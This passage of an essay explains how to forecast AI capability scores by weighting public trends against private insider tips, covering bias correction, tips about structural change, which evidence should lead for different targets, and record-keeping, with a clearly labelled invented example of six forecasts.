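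Averaging the trend with the tip can be worse than ignoring the tip. In the example, equal weights give a forecast of 176.25 with a typical error of 2.24, even if the two errors are independent, and the trend alone has a smaller typical error. Averaging two forecasts with independent errors beats using the better one alone only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's.

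The forecaster still gains little by fine-tuning the weight. If he gives the tip a weight of 0.1, his typical error is 1.84 when the errors are independent and 2.03 when their correlation is 0.5, both close to the best he could do. So moving about a tenth of the way from the trend towards the tip is a reasonable default for a source with no track record. Here, that gives a forecast of 174.9.

The default weight on a tip should be higher when the trend is less certain. Epoch's published 90% range for the next record-setting model implies a typical error of about 2.7 points. Using 2.7 instead of 2 would give an independent tip a weight of 0.31.

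Collecting more private reports brings diminishing returns. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 1978 finding that most of the improvement from combining forecasts comes from the first two or three. A second source at a different company is probably more useful than four friends of the first source.

### Biased sources

The formula assumes unbiased forecasts, so the forecaster must correct for bias first. If an insider's past tips were 3 points too high on average, her tip of 178 should be lowered to 175. If that tip is independent and has a weight of 0.2, it moves the forecast only to 174.6.

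A forecaster with no record of an insider's past tips has to guess her bias from her incentives. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of contests in which only the best forecaster wins. The best strategy in such a contest is to exaggerate whatever you know that others don't. This improves the average of many entries because it makes them more varied. A forecaster with a single tip gets the exaggeration without the benefit of averaging, and an insider who wants to impress her friends has much the same incentive to exaggerate as the contestants.

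Adding more sources doesn't correct a bias they all share. If five employees all hope to profit from the same share sale, their forecasts may all be too optimistic, and averaging them won't fix that.

### Tips about structural change

The formula is also unsuitable when a tip is about something that would break the trend, such as a new training method or a decision to stop releasing models. The formula relies on typical errors from the past, and such a tip implies that the past is no longer a good guide.

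Suppose the insider says her company has found a training method that will add 7 points to the trend's forecast, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance she is right. His forecast is then centred on 174.5 if she is wrong and 181.5 if she is right. The weighted average is 176.6, but his typical error rises from 2 points to 3.8. The Bates–Granger formula can't produce this increase because the combined error it calculates is never larger than that of the better forecast. A tip about structural change should often make a forecaster less certain. He would do better to publish both scenarios than a single number between them.

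Redwood Research doubted the claim that Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, but said it would radically shorten its timelines if it believed the claim. Saying how the forecast would change if the claim were true is more useful than giving the claim a small weight in an average.

Public data can help estimate how likely a structural change is. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an acceleration in their index as a reason to investigate further, because the index has a high rate of false alarms. Suppose an alarm has a 40% chance of being right, as estimated earlier, and a private report then arrives that is three times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. The probability that the acceleration is real rises to about two-thirds, as long as the report doesn't rely on the same scores that set off the alarm.

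### Which evidence should lead

The right starting point depends on which of the four targets one is forecasting.

| Target | Evidence that should lead | Evidence that should correct it | What would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next public score on a named benchmark | Recent scores on that benchmark | The room left below its ceiling, changes of harness, and how well a related index is rising | The developer publishes a score for a finished model before its release, or the evaluator replaces the tasks |
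| General capability of the best released model | The trend in the ECI | Disclosed results of finished models, planned release dates and independent tips | Good evidence of a structural change, such as a halt to releases, or an index that fails its checks |
| Capability of the best unreleased model | A recent assessment by an outside evaluator with access | The public trend plus insiders' usual lead, then developers' disclosures and tips | The assessment is more than about six months old, or covers a company that is no longer ahead |
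| Usefulness in real work | Success rates on real tasks and measurements of finished work | Benchmark trends with a lag, then staff surveys | The developer changes its method or stops publishing, which leaves the lagged benchmarks as the better guide |

Private evidence takes priority over public trends only for unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But a developer's own figure is not equivalent to an outside evaluator's, and METR's assessment currently covers only Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google, a forecaster still has to start with the public trend and add the usual lead of unreleased models over public ones.

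The table's six-month cutoff is a judgement based on how quickly new models make old results obsolete. It is best to write such conditions down beforehand, because someone who waits for the news before deciding what would count can too easily decide that it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do this. One trigger they suggest is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

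### Keeping a record

To find out whether private reports help him, a forecaster has to record what he would have predicted without them. For each question, he should save one forecast based on public trends, a second after reading the disclosures, and a third after hearing from private sources, all before the outcome is known. Costa recommends that a dated forecast also report details such as the benchmark's version, the exact model and harness, the computing budget, how far the sources depend on one another, and scoring rules fixed in advance.

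A forecaster should log every private tip, even the ones they ignored, with its date and where the source got it. Otherwise they'll mostly remember the ones that came true.

Here is an invented record of six ECI forecasts, with disclosures left out for simplicity. The final forecast gives each tip a weight of 0.2.

| Trend | Tip | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 164 | 160.8 | 161 |
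| 163 | 162 | 162.8 | 162 |
| 167 | 172 | 168.0 | 166 |
| 170 | 173 | 170.6 | 172 |
| 174 | 180 | 175.2 | 176 |
| 178 | 180 | 178.4 | 177 |

The tips did badly on their own, with a typical error of 3.4 points against 1.4 for the trend. Yet the final forecasts had a typical error of 1.2 and were closer than the trend four times out of six. To estimate how much weight the tips deserved, the forecaster can use the same kind of equation that Romer and Romer used to test the Federal Reserve's forecasts:

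outcome − trend = α + β × (tip − trend)

Here β is the weight and α allows for bias. With α set to zero, β is 0.18. But the tips were 2.8 points too high on average, and estimating α as well raises β to 0.31.

Neither number is reliable yet. The 95% interval for the second runs from −0.41 to 1.03, so the data are consistent with giving the tips no weight or all of it. If the true weight were 0.2 and the errors were the size assumed earlier, the forecaster would need about 30 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of showing that the tips helped. At one ECI forecast a quarter, that would take more than seven years.

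A forecaster can learn sooner whether private tips improve his forecasts by predicting many smaller outcomes, such as release dates and scores on individual benchmarks. For yes-or-no questions, he can compare Brier scores with and without the tips. Ten questions that all depend on the same model release still provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

A source with a poor record may be worth keeping among the sources being combined, with a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues cite a case where a forecast that had added no useful information to another became the better of the two after a sudden shift, while the previously preferred forecast failed badly.
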